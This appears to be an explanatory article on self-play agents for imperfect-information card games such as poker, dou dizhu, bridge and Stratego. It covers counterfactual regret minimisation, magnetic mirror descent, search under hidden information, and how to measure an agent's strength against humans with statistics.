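# Do self-play agents reach human expert level at imperfect-information card games?

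## What are these games and agents, and what counts as expert level?

In most card games, each player holds cards that the others cannot see. Game theorists call these games of imperfect information. Chess and Go are games of perfect information because both sides see the whole board. Many of the strongest card-playing programs learn by self-play, which means they play enormous numbers of hands against current or past copies of themselves and gradually shift towards the choices that led to better results.

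Whether self-play programs reach human expert level depends on the game, and we can only tell if they have been tested against strong human players. Brown and Sandholm (2019), who introduced the six-player program Pluribus, report that programs have beaten elite professionals in both two-player and six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most common form of poker. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) describe a program they built that beat the best earlier programs at dou dizhu, a Chinese game with millions of players. They did not test it against people, so its results alone don't show how it compares with human players.

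### The games

Research has concentrated on a few kinds of game. *Valet* (Goadrich, Morenville and Piette, 2026), a set of 21 traditional card games for testing programs, lists betting, climbing and trick-taking games as three that recur.

Poker is the main betting game. Players hold private cards, bet in rounds, and win either by showing the best hand at the end or by making everyone else give up theirs. In Texas hold'em, each player combines two private cards with up to five face-up cards that all players share. "Heads-up" means only two players are playing.

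In shedding games, players try to be the first to get rid of their cards. Researchers most often study climbing games, a type of shedding game in which each play must beat the previous one with a higher card or combination. Examples are dou dizhu, GuanDan and Big 2. In dou dizhu, one "landlord" with 20 cards plays against two "peasants" with 17 each.

Bridge, skat and hearts are trick-taking games. Players take turns playing one card, following the suit led if they can, and the highest card usually takes the trick. A player who doesn't follow suit reveals to everyone that they have no cards of that suit. Bridge adds an auction between two partnerships, after which one hand, the dummy, goes face up on the table.

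In rummy, players draw a card, discard one, and try to collect sets and runs. Mahjong has the same structure but uses tiles. *CFR-p* (2023), a study of two-player mahjong, points out that a mahjong player's 13 hidden tiles keep changing, while a player's private cards in hold'em poker stay the same for the whole hand.

The standard cooperative game is Hanabi, in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. The team shares one score, and players may communicate only through limited hints. In collectible games such as Hearthstone and Magic: The Gathering, each player builds a deck beforehand from a large pool of cards, many with their own rules. At the start, the opponent doesn't know what is in the player's deck or hand.

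### How much is hidden

An information set is the set of all situations that look the same to the player who must act. For someone holding two kings at the start of a heads-up hold'em hand, it contains a situation for every pair of cards the opponent might have. As *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (2013) explains, a strategy can depend only on the information set, not on which situation in it is the real one.

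Hold'em has 1,326 possible two-card hands, and only 1,225 remain once a player rules out the two cards in view. A bridge player looking at 13 cards faces about 8.4 × 10¹⁶ possible layouts of the other three hands. *Transformer Based Planning in the Observation Space* (Rebstock, Solinas and colleagues, 2024) gives the same order of magnitude for hearts, which uses the same deal. A computer checking a billion of these layouts per second would need more than two and a half years. Once the dummy appears, only 26 cards in two hands remain hidden, as *A Bayesian framework for analyzing alleged cheating in sports through hidden codes* (2024) notes, and they can lie in about 10.4 million ways before anyone draws conclusions from the bidding.

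Sokota and colleagues count more than 3 × 10²⁴ complete deals in dou dizhu, including the player's own cards. The comparable figure for bridge is about 5.4 × 10²⁸. From the landlord's position, the 34 unseen cards can be split into two hands of 17 in roughly 2.3 billion ways, far more than in hold'em and far fewer than in bridge before the dummy is laid down. *DouZero* (2021), which describes an earlier dou dizhu program, cites an estimate of up to 10²³ situations per information set, which is hard to reconcile with the 2.3 billion figure. Much of the game's difficulty probably comes from the number of possible actions, which *DouZero* puts at 27,472, compared with about a hundred in mahjong.

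Even heads-up limit hold'em, a form of poker in which the rules fix the size of each bet, has about 3.2 × 10¹⁴ information sets, but each is small. Their size matters because the most successful poker methods need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows. According to Sokota and colleagues, this has confined those methods to games like hold'em.

### Agents that learn by self-play

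An agent is a program that chooses one player's moves. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as a method in which an agent improves by playing against copies or past versions of itself. The agent can start from random moves and needs no records of human games. Some agents first imitate human play and then switch to self-play, and older programs often relied on hand-written rules. Both are useful comparisons, but their strength is weaker evidence of what self-play can do by itself.

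Many of these agents learn a policy network, a neural network that takes what a player can see and returns a probability for each legal action, rather than the single best move a chess player might expect. Some add a second network that estimates the hidden cards, and many search ahead before each decision.

### Why good play must be random

Harold Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950) solves a version of poker small enough to work through by hand. The deck contains only a Jack, a Queen and a King. Two players each put in one chip and take one card, and the remaining card stays out of play. The first player either bets one more chip or checks (passes without betting). If the first player bets, the second can call by matching the bet, in which case the higher card wins, or fold and lose the chip already put in. If the first player checks, the second can also check, in which case the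 higher card wins one chip. The second player can instead bet, and the first must then call or fold.

Obviously, a player should never call a bet with the Jack or fold the King. It is harder to decide whether to bet the Jack as a bluff, and Kuhn found a family of correct strategies for the first player. For any number α between 0 and 1/3, the first player bets the Jack with probability α and the King with probability 3α. The first player always checks the Queen and, if the opponent then bets, calls with probability α + 1/3.

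The first player bets with a King three times as often as with a Jack so that a second player holding the Queen does equally well by calling or folding. The second player knows that the other card is a Jack or a King, and at this ratio a bet comes from a Jack one time in four. Calling wins two chips a quarter of the time and loses two chips the rest of the time, for an average loss of one chip. Folding also loses one chip.

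If the first player bets every King and never the Jack, a bet reveals the King. The second player then folds every Queen, so the King wins only the opponent's first chip. Kuhn's table of payoffs implies that the first player loses at least 1/9 of a chip per hand to an opponent who has worked out this pattern, even when playing the Queen as well as possible. That is twice the 1/18 the first player loses under correct play, which Kuhn attributed to having to act first. Bluffing with every Jack is worse, because the opponent then calls with every Queen and the first player loses at least 5/18 of a chip per hand.

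The first player can give up bluffing without reducing their expected winnings by setting α to zero. They must then never open by betting with the King either, so that a check could still mean any card, and they must call with the Queen exactly one time in three. The second player has no such choice, because Kuhn's solution requires them to bet the Jack after a check one time in three and call a bet with the Queen one time in three.

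A chess player can judge a move by the position it leads to, but Sokota and colleagues stress that under imperfect information, a decision's value also depends on what the same player would have done with other cards. For example, a bet with the King earns extra money only because the same player sometimes bets with the Jack.

Kuhn's solution is an equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player gains by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player wins exactly what the other loses, exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of equilibrium. It is the amount a perfect counter-strategy would win against that strategy beyond the value of the game, and it is zero for a strategy that is part of an equilibrium. The honest player above loses at least 1/9 of a chip per hand where correct play loses 1/18, so the exploitability of that strategy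 is at least 1/18 of a chip per hand.

### What an equilibrium guarantees

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy does not lose on average against any opponent, as long as the two alternate seats. In Kuhn's game, an equal gain in the second seat offsets the average loss of 1/18 in the first. Brown and Sandholm observe that all the superhuman programs for two-player zero-sum games up to 2019, from checkers to no-limit poker, came from trying to approximate an equilibrium rather than exploit an opponent's weaknesses.

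Equilibrium play does not guarantee a profit against weak opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each option a third of the time, which breaks even on average against everybody, including someone who always throws rock. In poker, opponents make mistakes that lose them money even against an equilibrium strategy. Still, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) point out in *AlphaExploitem* that equilibrium play wins less from weak opponents than a strategy aimed at their particular errors.

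With three or more players, even the modest guarantee fails. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a voting game in which three players each pick 0 or 1. If all three agree, nobody gains or loses. Otherwise, the two in the majority win half a point each and the third player loses a point. Everyone picking 0 is an equilibrium, and so is everyone picking 1. An agent that has learned from self-play to pick 0 is following an exact equilibrium strategy, but it loses a point every round against two players who always pick 1. Its training could not have revealed this weakness, because its copies always made the same choice it did.

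Opponents can also work together against one player. *Game-theoretic analysis of Guts Poker* (2021) studies a gambling game that, with three or more players, has an equilibrium where everyone breaks even on average. But if two of three players coordinate, the third loses on average. Ge and colleagues prove that in some symmetric games, even opponents who independently choose different fixed strategies can leave the remaining player with no way to get an equal share.

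Equilibrium strategies can still work well in games with more than two players. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) describes an agent that did well with one in three-player Kuhn poker. Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker, although its method has no known guarantee of finding an equilibrium in that game.

Partnership games are an awkward middle case. Bridge has two sides, and what one side wins the other loses. Ge and colleagues treat two-team games as mostly similar to two-player ones, which seems fair when one program controls both partners. But an equilibrium for a partnership is a joint plan that includes what each bid or card means to the partner, and any guarantee holds only if both partners follow the whole plan. In Hanabi, for example, one player may give a hint meaning "play this card" to a partner who has learned to read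 it as "keep this card". Each convention may be part of an excellent plan, but the two players will do badly together. An agent that has only partnered with copies of itself has not had to deal with such mismatches.

### Beginners, experts and the best in the world

Outside two-player games, researchers cannot prove from theory that an agent is strong, so the evidence has to come from play. Brown and Sandholm took this view of six-player poker, where they aimed to build a program that consistently defeats human opponents, including elite professionals, regardless of its game-theoretic properties.

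A win is better evidence of an agent's skill when the opponent is stronger. Beating beginners or casual players shows little more than that the agent has learned the game. Expert level means results at least equal to those of titled, professional or top-rated human players under the same conditions. Superhuman level means results reliably better than those of the best human players. A match against one good professional may not distinguish expert from superhuman play, partly because luck in the cards can hide a small difference in skill.

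Researchers also use the phrase "state of the art", which usually compares programs with other programs. A paper by Sokota and colleagues includes both this kind of comparison and one with a human. At Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, their agent played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1, which is direct evidence that it is superhuman. Their dou dizhu agent beat two well-known programs, *DouZero*'s and a successor called PerfectDou, which makes it the best of the three but doesn't show that it matches human experts. Even if one of the beaten programs had matched human experts, the new agent might not, because A can beat B, and B can beat C, while C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors.

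## How do agents learn and search when cards are hidden?

The simplest form of self-play trains an agent to beat its latest copy, replaces the copy with the winner, and repeats. In rock-paper-scissors, this produces a cycle instead of improvement. If the first version always throws rock, the second learns to throw paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each version wins every round against the one before it, which would look like steady progress, but the fourth version is identical to the first. Zhang and colleagues call games with such loops non-transitive.

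Changing the strategy in small steps doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an agent and its copy both throw rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. Against this mix, paper gains 0.1 points per round on average, rock breaks even and scissors loses 0.1. If the agent changes each probability by a tenth of these amounts, it moves to 40% rock, 31% paper and 29% scissors. This increases its Euclidean distance from the equilibrium of one third each by about 1.5%, because the step goes around the equilibrium rather than towards it. Every later step does the same, so the strategy spirals outwards. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) note in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* that updates of this kind cycle or diverge however small the steps are.

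The same loop occurs in Kuhn's three-card poker. If a player folds every Queen, the opponent starts bluffing. The player then starts calling, the opponent stops bluffing, and folding the Queen becomes the better choice again.

Counterfactual regret minimisation handles such loops by averaging all the strategies produced during training, and regularised updates handle them by damping each change. Deep Monte Carlo has no protection against them but has still produced strong programs.

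### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Regret is the extra amount a player would have won by choosing a different action if everyone else had acted the same. Neller and Lanctot (2013) explain it in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* with a game of rock-paper-scissors for a dollar. A player throws rock, the opponent throws paper, and the player loses the dollar. Paper would have tied, so the regret for paper is 1. Scissors would have won a dollar instead of losing one, so the regret for scissors is 2. The regret for rock is 0.

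A rule called regret matching turns these numbers into the next strategy. The player adds up the regrets for each action over all rounds and chooses each action with a probability proportional to its total. After the first round, the probabilities are 0 for rock, 1/3 for paper and 2/3 for scissors. Suppose the player next throws scissors and loses to rock. This adds 1 to the total for rock, 2 to the total for paper and nothing to the total for scissors. The totals are now 1, 3 and 2, so the next probabilities are 1/6, 3/6 and 2/6. Negative totals count as zero, and if no total is positive, the player chooses each action with equal probability.

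In a real match, an opponent who knew that a player was using regret matching could predict and exploit the player's bias. The method is more useful as a calculation in which a program plays both sides. The latest strategies still swing wildly, as Neller and Lanctot stress, but in a two-player zero-sum game the average of all the strategies used so far approaches an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a phase with too much paper and a later phase with too much scissors offset each other in the average.

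Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007), in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, extended this idea to games with many decisions and hidden cards. Their method, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), keeps a separate total for every action in every information set. After T passes through the game, the total for action a in information set I is

R(I, a) = Σₜ wₜ(I) × [vₜ(I, a) − vₜ(I)], summed over t = 1 to T.

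Here vₜ(I) is the player's average result from that point on under the strategies of pass t, and vₜ(I, a) is the average result if the player always chooses a there and otherwise keeps to the same strategy. The weight wₜ(I) is the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices lead to I, assuming that the player does everything possible to get there. This assumption is what makes the regret "counterfactual". As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, it keeps the updates going even in information sets that the player's current strategy rarely reaches. Regret matching then sets the probabilities for the next pass:

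probability of a = R⁺(I, a) / Σ_b R⁺(I, b),

where R⁺ is the total with negative values replaced by zero.

The first passes through Kuhn's game show how this works. All totals start at zero, so both players begin by choosing at random. Take the first player's opening decision with the Jack. A bet wins one chip if the opponent folds and loses two if the opponent calls, for an average of −0.5. A check averages −1.25, because the Jack loses every comparison of cards and the player sometimes calls a bet with it. Choosing between the two at random averages −0.875, so the regret is +0.375 for betting and −0.375 for checking. (The weight is the one-in-three chance of holding the Jack. It is the same on every pass, so it doesn't affect the proportions.)

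On the second pass, the first player therefore bets every Jack. The opponent has learned to call with every Queen and King, so the bluff now loses two chips every time, while checking and then folding would lose only one. This adds 0 to the total for betting and 1 to the total for checking, which brings them to 0.375 and 0.625. On the third pass, the first player bluffs with probability 0.375, already close to the range of 0 to 1/3 that Kuhn found to be correct. The strategy keeps swinging as the opponent reacts, but the swings in the average get smaller.

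Zinkevich and colleagues proved that if both players' average regret per pass is below ε, their average strategies form an equilibrium to within 2ε, meaning that neither player could gain more than 2ε by switching strategies. They also proved that after T passes the average regret shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, so halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many passes. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) reports that CFR is much faster than this in practice. A variant called CFR+ resets negative totals to zero after each pass and gives later strategies more weight in the average. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, its error falls roughly in proportion to 1/T in experiments, so halving it takes only about twice as many passes.

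Zinkevich and colleagues ran their main test on a simplified version of heads-up limit hold'em that treats similar hands as the same, which cut the number of information sets to about 57 million. Their program made two billion passes, each with one sampled deal, in less than 14 days on four processors. In the simplified game, a perfect opponent could win 0.0022 small bets per hand against the resulting strategy, compared with 0.75 against a player who always folds. A low figure in the simplified game doesn't guarantee a low one in real hold'em, where opponents can exploit differences between hands that the strategy ignores.

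The main practical difficulty with CFR is the size of the game. In its original form, CFR stores a number for each action in each information set, and unsimplified limit hold'em has hundreds of trillions of information sets. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* replaces the stored table with neural networks that estimate the regrets. The proof for CFR also covers only two-player zero-sum games. *DouZero* describes CFR and its variants as often unsound in dou dizhu, where two players cooperate against a third.

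### Deep Monte Carlo

Monte Carlo methods estimate how good an action is by averaging the final results of games in which the agent chose it. *DouZero* does this with three neural networks, one for each seat in dou dizhu. At each turn, the agent uses the network for its seat to predict the final result of every legal play and makes the play with the highest prediction. Occasionally it makes a random play instead, to explore alternatives. When the game ends, the program attaches the final score to every play the agent made. It then adjusts the networks to reduce the squared difference between their predictions and these scores, and uses the adjusted networks to play the next games.

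An excellent play still gets a bad score if the agent loses the game. The method needs a lot of data because only an average over many games can separate the quality of a play from luck. It still suits Dou dizhu because every game ends and a computer can simulate many games at once.

A more common method, deep Q-learning, trains each prediction towards the network's own highest prediction at the next turn instead of the final score. That highest prediction tends to be too high when there are many legal plays, and one ordinary-looking hand in the *DouZero* paper has 391. If all 391 were equally good, random errors in the network's estimates would almost certainly make the highest one too high, and training would pass this error back to the previous turn. Training on final scores avoids this bias. It also uses the result of a game directly to train the prediction for the first play, while deep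 Q-learning has to pass information back one turn at a time.

*DouZero* also feeds the play into the network, as a grid showing how many cards of each rank it contains. This helps the agent apply what it has learned to plays it has rarely or never made. For example, a good result from playing three Kings with a spare 3 can raise the prediction for three Jacks with a spare 3. A network with a separate output for each possible play would have to learn about each one mostly from scratch. The system trained in days on one server with four graphics processors.

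The method has an obvious weakness in theory. Apart from random plays during training, the agent always makes the play with the highest prediction, so it doesn't deliberately randomise. In Kuhn's game, any such agent is exploitable, because correct play requires each side to randomise with at least one card. Nothing in the method prevents loops like those in rock-paper-scissors, either. *DouZero*'s good results suggest that predictability does less harm in dou dizhu than in poker, but nobody has measured how much. Computing exploitability is infeasible in a game that large, and the two peasants make it hard even to define.

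### Regularised policy updates

A policy network can learn the probability of choosing each action directly, without first learning the action's value. After each batch of games, training shifts probability towards the actions that did better than expected. Researchers often use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far one update can move the network. As the rock-paper-scissors example shows, limiting the steps isn't enough to prevent cycling. Regularised methods continually pull the policy towards a reference strategy, such as one that chooses all legal actions equally often.

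Magnetic mirror descent, the method that Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues introduced, combines the two restraints in one formula:

new(a) ∝ [old(a) × reference(a)^(ηα) × exp(η × q(a))]^(1/(1 + ηα)).

In this formula, q(a) is the estimated result of action a, η (eta) is the step size, and α (alpha) is the strength of the pull towards the reference strategy. The symbol ∝ means that the program calculates the right-hand side for every action and then scales the results so that they add up to 1. The new strategy maximises the expected result minus two penalties. One penalty grows with the distance from the reference strategy and is proportional to α. The other grows with the distance from the old strategy and is proportional to 1/η, so a larger η allows larger steps.

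For example, two actions might each have old and reference probabilities of one half, with estimated results of 1 and 0, η = 1 and α = 0.5. The old and reference probabilities contribute the same factor to both actions, so they cancel. This leaves exp(1)^(1/1.5), or about 1.95, for the first action and 1 for the second. Dividing by their sum gives the first action a probability of about 0.66. Without the pull toward the reference probabilities, it would have risen to 0.73.

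If the estimates stay the same, a second update raises the probability to 0.75, and further updates take it towards 0.88. It stops there because the pull towards one half cancels out the benefit of moving further. Without that pull, the probability would go to 1.

In rock-paper-scissors, the pull turns the outward spiral into an inward one. Starting again from 40%, 30% and 30%, with η = 0.1, α = 0.5 and an even mix as the reference, one update brings the strategy about 5% closer to the equilibrium. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues proved that, with a small enough step size, both players' strategies approach a fixed point exponentially fast. For games with several decisions, the proof applies to a version that updates a player's plan for the whole game at once. Neural-network agents use a simpler version that updates each information set separately. It also converged in the experiments, but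 it has no such proof.

The fixed point isn't quite an equilibrium of the original game. An agent that settles at 0.88 in the two-action example makes the worse choice 12% of the time. *NashDreamer* (2026) notes that exploitability therefore never falls to zero while the reference strategy and the pull stay fixed. Programs can get closer to equilibrium by weakening the pull during training, although according to *NashDreamer*, there is no known proof that this converges.

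Magnetic mirror descent seems to work well in practice. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues tested it on four small games, including Kuhn's poker and the slightly larger Leduc poker. With a gradually weakening pull, it did about as well as CFR or better, though CFR+ remained the best. In Leduc poker, it took fewer than 1,000 updates to reach a level of exploitability that had taken an earlier regularised method 200,000. It also reached that level with its latest strategy rather than an average. This is a major advantage in large games, because the play of thousands of successive neural networks is much harder to average than stored tables.

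They also trained neural networks on two small board games in which players can't see each other's pieces. After ten million training steps, estimated exploitability was much lower for magnetic mirror descent than for PPO, which didn't improve reliably with more training. These estimates come from training a second agent to exploit the first, so they are too low if the second agent misses a weakness.

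*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (Patwa, 2026) provides some evidence from a real card game. Pulling an agent toward a reference strategy that chooses every action equally often amounts to giving it a bonus for random play, and Patwa tested such a bonus in four-player Big 2. Each agent trained on 320,000 games, then played 1,000 against three copies of a program with hand-written rules. An agent as strong as that program would win 25% of the time. Agents trained with PPO won 37.1% without the bonus, 43.5% with a moderate one and 39.7% with a larger one.

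Monte Carlo learning in the style of *DouZero* won 32.5% of its games in the same test, and Q-learning won 27.3%. Patwa also trained the agent with the moderate bonus against older saved versions of itself, which lowered its win rate from 43.5% to 40.6%. Each figure comes from a single training run, and luck over 1,000 games could easily shift it by a point or two, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Training was also short, at 7 to 13 hours on a laptop, and Patwa suggests that Monte Carlo learning might catch up with more time, which would fit its success in dou dizhu.

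### Search that guesses the cards

A trained network can choose an action immediately, but many programs improve on this choice with test-time search. In chess, this means playing out possible continuations from the current position. In a card game with hidden cards, the program has only partial information about the current position.

Determinised search handles hidden cards by guessing what they are. *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave, 2024) describes the standard version. The program deals the unseen cards at random, consistent with what it knows, and estimates how the game would end after each legal action if everyone could see all the cards. It repeats this for many deals and chooses the action with the best average result. The method is fast because games with visible cards are much easier to solve, and it has long been among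 the best for trick-taking games such as bridge and skat.

Its main error is called strategy fusion. The program solves each guessed deal separately and so uses a different plan for each one, but a real player can't tell the deals apart and has to use the same plan for all of them.

Suppose a bridge player needs one more trick and can win it by guessing which opponent holds a missing queen, with each opponent equally likely to have it. The player can instead try another suit, which works 70% of the time but gives up the chance to guess. The program deals 100 layouts, 50 with the queen on the left and 50 with it on the right, and considers a neutral move that leaves the guess for later. The solver sees where the queen is in each layout, so it always guesses right. The neutral move therefore scores 100 out of 100, compared with 70 for the other suit. The program makes the neutral move, but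 it can't see the queen when it has to guess on the next turn, so it wins just 50% of the time.

The error can also make opponents look too strong. Arjonilla and colleagues give an example in which the first player can either quit, for a loss of 0.6 points, or secretly choose rock, paper or scissors against an opponent. Playing is worth 0 on average, so quitting is a mistake. In each guessed position, however, the solver lets the opponent see the choice and beat it, so playing appears to be worth −1 and the program quits.

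For the same reason, determinised search assigns no value to bluffing, hiding a strong hand, or playing a card just to find out where other cards are, all of which are useless once every card is face up.

Arjonilla and colleagues reduce strategy fusion by delaying the assumption that all cards are visible. Their program builds a small game from the next few moves and solves it with a method that accounts for information sets, such as CFR. It assumes visible cards only when it estimates what happens after those moves. They proved that adding a move to the small game never increases the number of information sets with strategy fusion, and that extending it to the end of the game removes the problem. Searching that far is rarely feasible because the number of positions multiplies with each extra move. In their experiments, they looked three moves ahead, which helped most in the games where strategy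 fusion matters most.

### How Ataraxos trains and searches

Sokota and colleagues beat Pim Niemeijer at Stratego with Ataraxos, a program that searches without ever assuming that the hidden information is visible. They released a preprint in 2025, and Zewe (2026) reports in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* that the paper was published in *Nature* on 30 September 2026. The board game matters here because Sokota and colleagues used the same design for the card games dou dizhu and Hanabi and tested its parts most thoroughly in Stratego.

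Each Stratego player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and the opponent learns what a piece is only when it fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements. The successful poker programs search by considering every hand each player could hold. Gabriele Farina, the senior author, told Zewe that techniques developed for poker "definitely could not scale in this setting".

Ataraxos learns from scratch by self-play with regularised policy updates. Early in training, the updates are large and the pull towards a random reference strategy is strong, and both then decrease together. For the network that moves the pieces, the strength of the pull falls from 0.05 to about 0.002 over some 42,000 rounds. Sokota and colleagues found that the agent didn't reach its potential if they weakened the pull too slowly. When they weakened it too quickly, the agent improved fast at first, but its play lost most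 of its randomness, after which it learned little and was often easy to exploit.

After this training, Ataraxos plays more games against itself to train a belief network, which estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are. The true answers are available because the program controls both sides. The network predicts the pieces one at a time, taking its earlier predictions into account so that the complete arrangement makes sense as a whole. Since people may play very differently from Ataraxos, Sokota and colleagues randomly disabled parts of the network during training, a standard technique to help it handle unfamiliar positions.

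Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. It took 16 Nvidia H100 chips a week to learn to play, and four chips another four days to train the belief network. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash, an earlier Stratego program from DeepMind, cost between $3 million and $4.5 million to train. Their estimate relies partly on a DeepNash author's memory of how long the training took, but even with a large error, Ataraxos would be far cheaper. Ataraxos saves money with a simulator that handles roughly ten million board updates per second. It also needs far fewer games, about 160 million compared with 5.5 billion for DeepNash. One reason may be that it learns only from the moves whose results differed most from its predictions, at most a quarter of the total. This made each training round about 2.5 times faster and, to the researchers' surprise, also led to stronger play.

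During a game, Ataraxos chooses each move as follows:

1. It draws possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces from the belief network. The number is about 1,000 divided by the number of legal moves, so with 25 legal moves it draws 40 arrangements.
2. It tries every legal move in every arrangement. After the first move, the trained network plays 39 more moves, acting for both sides.
3. It uses the network to predict the result from each final position, and averages these predictions for each legal move.
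4. It puts the averages into the formula for magnetic mirror descent to get new probabilities for the current decision, and then picks a move at random according to those probabilities.

The last step applies one more round of learning to a single decision. In the formula, the step size is 50 and the strength of the pull is 0.002. Results range from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, so scoring 0.02 higher is like gaining one percentage point of winning chances. If two moves start with equal probabilities and one scores 0.02 higher, the update gives the better move a probability of about 0.71. A larger step than in training is safe here because the estimates are more accurate and the change affects no other position.

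This search avoids the mistake in the bridge example because the trained network chooses each later move using only the information that the player making it would have. If the player has to guess where a queen is, the network guesses wrong in about half of the sampled layouts, so a move that postpones the guess correctly scores about 50 out of 100.

Sokota and colleagues used Elo ratings to measure how much each part of the search contributes. A 100-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 64%.

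| Version of Ataraxos | Elo | 95% interval | Seconds per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 2095 | 2091–2100 | 0.004 |
| Full search | 2218 | 2177–2266 | 1.26 |
| Shorter search (200 playouts of 10 moves) | 2169 | 2153–2186 | 0.26 |
| Belief based on random play | 2148 | 2108–2188 | 1.07 |
| No pull towards the reference strategy | 2174 | 2138–2215 | 1.26 |
| No penalty for leaving the trained policy | 1733 | 1701–1761 | 1.26 |

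Search adds 123 Elo points, which would correspond to a score of about 67% against the version without search. Sokota and colleagues caution that Elo is only a rough guide in Stratego, partly because good players randomise so much that margins shrink. A search that assumes the opponent arranged and moved the pieces at random reaches a rating of 2148, so the trained belief network seems to account for a little over half of the improvement, though the wide intervals leave the exact share uncertain. Removing the pull towards the reference strategy lowers the rating by 44 points, which could be due to chance.

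Removing the penalty for leaving the trained policy has by far the largest effect, lowering the rating to 1733, which is 362 points worse than using no search. Without the penalty, a move that scores 0.02 higher than another gets a probability of more than 99.99%, so the program almost always plays whatever did best in its simulations. But the simulated opponent is a copy of the program's own network, and Sokota and colleagues explain that the search then exploits peculiarities of that network which other opponents don't share.

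The penalty also limits how much the search can achieve. The search makes only one update, so extra computing time eventually stops helping. Sokota and colleagues suggest that a more elaborate search could keep improving.

The card-game versions follow the same steps with a few changes. In dou dizhu, the belief network goes through the unseen cards from the highest rank to the lowest and predicts which of the other two players holds each one. A single play can combine many cards, so the program builds it in stages and runs a search at each stage, simulating about 200 games to the end. In Hanabi, the hidden cards are the agent's own, and each search uses 10,000 simulated games. Training took little compute, with two days on four H100 chips for the dou dizhu policy and two days on a single, less powerful chip for each Hanabi policy.

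## How can a card match show that an agent is stronger than a person?

A card match has to be long enough for a difference in skill to show through the luck of the deal. Suppose an agent would beat a certain player in 55% of games over the long run. To show this, it has to win more often than chance would explain if the two were equally good. Between equal players, and without draws, each player's share of the wins over n games falls within

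1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

of 50% in about 95% of matches. This margin shrinks to five percentage points after about 385 games. After 100 games it is still almost ten points, so a score of 55 to 45 means very little.

Even 385 games may not be enough. An agent with a true win rate of 55% will score below 55% in about half of such matches, and the test will then miss its advantage. Detecting the advantage four times out of five takes about 780 games. The number of games needed also rises steeply as the gap narrows. Telling 51% from 50% takes about 9,600 games.

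A large advantage takes far fewer games to detect than a small one. When Ataraxos played Pim Niemeijer at Stratego, it won 15 of the 16 games that weren't drawn, which an equal player would manage only about once in 3,900 matches. Sokota and colleagues point out that this calculation treats the games as independent, which they weren't, because Niemeijer could adjust his play. They also tested a version without search against him at Barrage, a form of Stratego with eight pieces per side, and it won 26 games, lost 21 and drew 3. An equal player would do at least that well more than a quarter of the time.

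Poker needs even longer matches because a few large pots can outweigh hundreds of small ones. Players measure their results in big blinds per 100 hands, a big blind being the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. According to *DeepStack* (2017), which describes a heads-up poker program, professionals consider an edge of 5 big blinds per 100 hands sizable. If results typically vary by 100 big blinds per 100 hands (the standard deviation), the number of hands needed to detect this edge is

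100 × (1.96 × 100 / 5)² ≈ 150,000.

The real spread can be larger. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) reports a standard deviation equivalent to 130 big blinds per 100 hands, measured over a million hands between two copies of a program. That spread raises the requirement to about 260,000 hands. The paper also describes a match in which four professionals played 80,000 hands over seven days against a program called Claudico. Claudico lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, a huge loss by professional standards, yet the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. This roughly matches the formula, which gives a margin of error of 9 big blinds per 100 hands for a spread of 130 after 80,000 hands.

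### Playing the same cards twice

Players can reduce the effect of luck by playing each deal twice and exchanging seats the second time. Suppose an agent holds two aces against a person's two kings and wins 40 big blinds. That win is weak evidence of skill, because aces usually beat kings. If the agent then plays the same deal with the kings and loses only 35 big blinds, it is five big blinds ahead over the two hands, and better cards can't be the reason.

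A person would remember the cards the second time, so a human match of this kind needs two people in separate rooms. One plays the aces against the agent while the other plays the kings, and they add their results. Bridge tournaments similarly have different pairs play identical deals at different tables.

Programs can play the same deal twice because they can forget the first game. For dou dizhu, Sokota and colleagues tested Ataraxos on 10,000 duplicate deals against each of the two earlier programs. One agent played the landlord against two copies of the other, then they swapped roles and replayed the same cards. This cancels any advantage that the deal gives to one side.

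Some luck remains because a good poker agent randomises. It might bluff in one of the two hands and not in the other, and one early raise can turn a small pot into a very large one.

### Subtracting luck with AIVAT

AIVAT, short for action-informed value assessment tool, estimates how much luck affected each hand and subtracts it. Suppose an agent and a person have each bet 100 chips with one card to come, and the agent will win with 80% of the remaining cards. It will either gain or lose 100 chips, but on average it gains 60. AIVAT applies a correction at each such event:

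corrected result = chips won + Σ (average value before the event − value after it).

The correction is 60 − 100 = −40 if a good card comes and 60 + 100 = +160 if a bad card comes. The corrected result is 60 either way, so the luck of the last card no longer affects it.

In practice, the values are only estimates. Suppose the program wrongly values the good card at 50 chips and the bad one at −50, for an average of 30. The corrections are then −20 and +80, and the corrected results are 80 and −20. These still average 60, because the good card comes four times out of five. Poor estimates leave more luck in the results but don't favour either side. Burch and colleagues proved this for any estimates fixed in advance.

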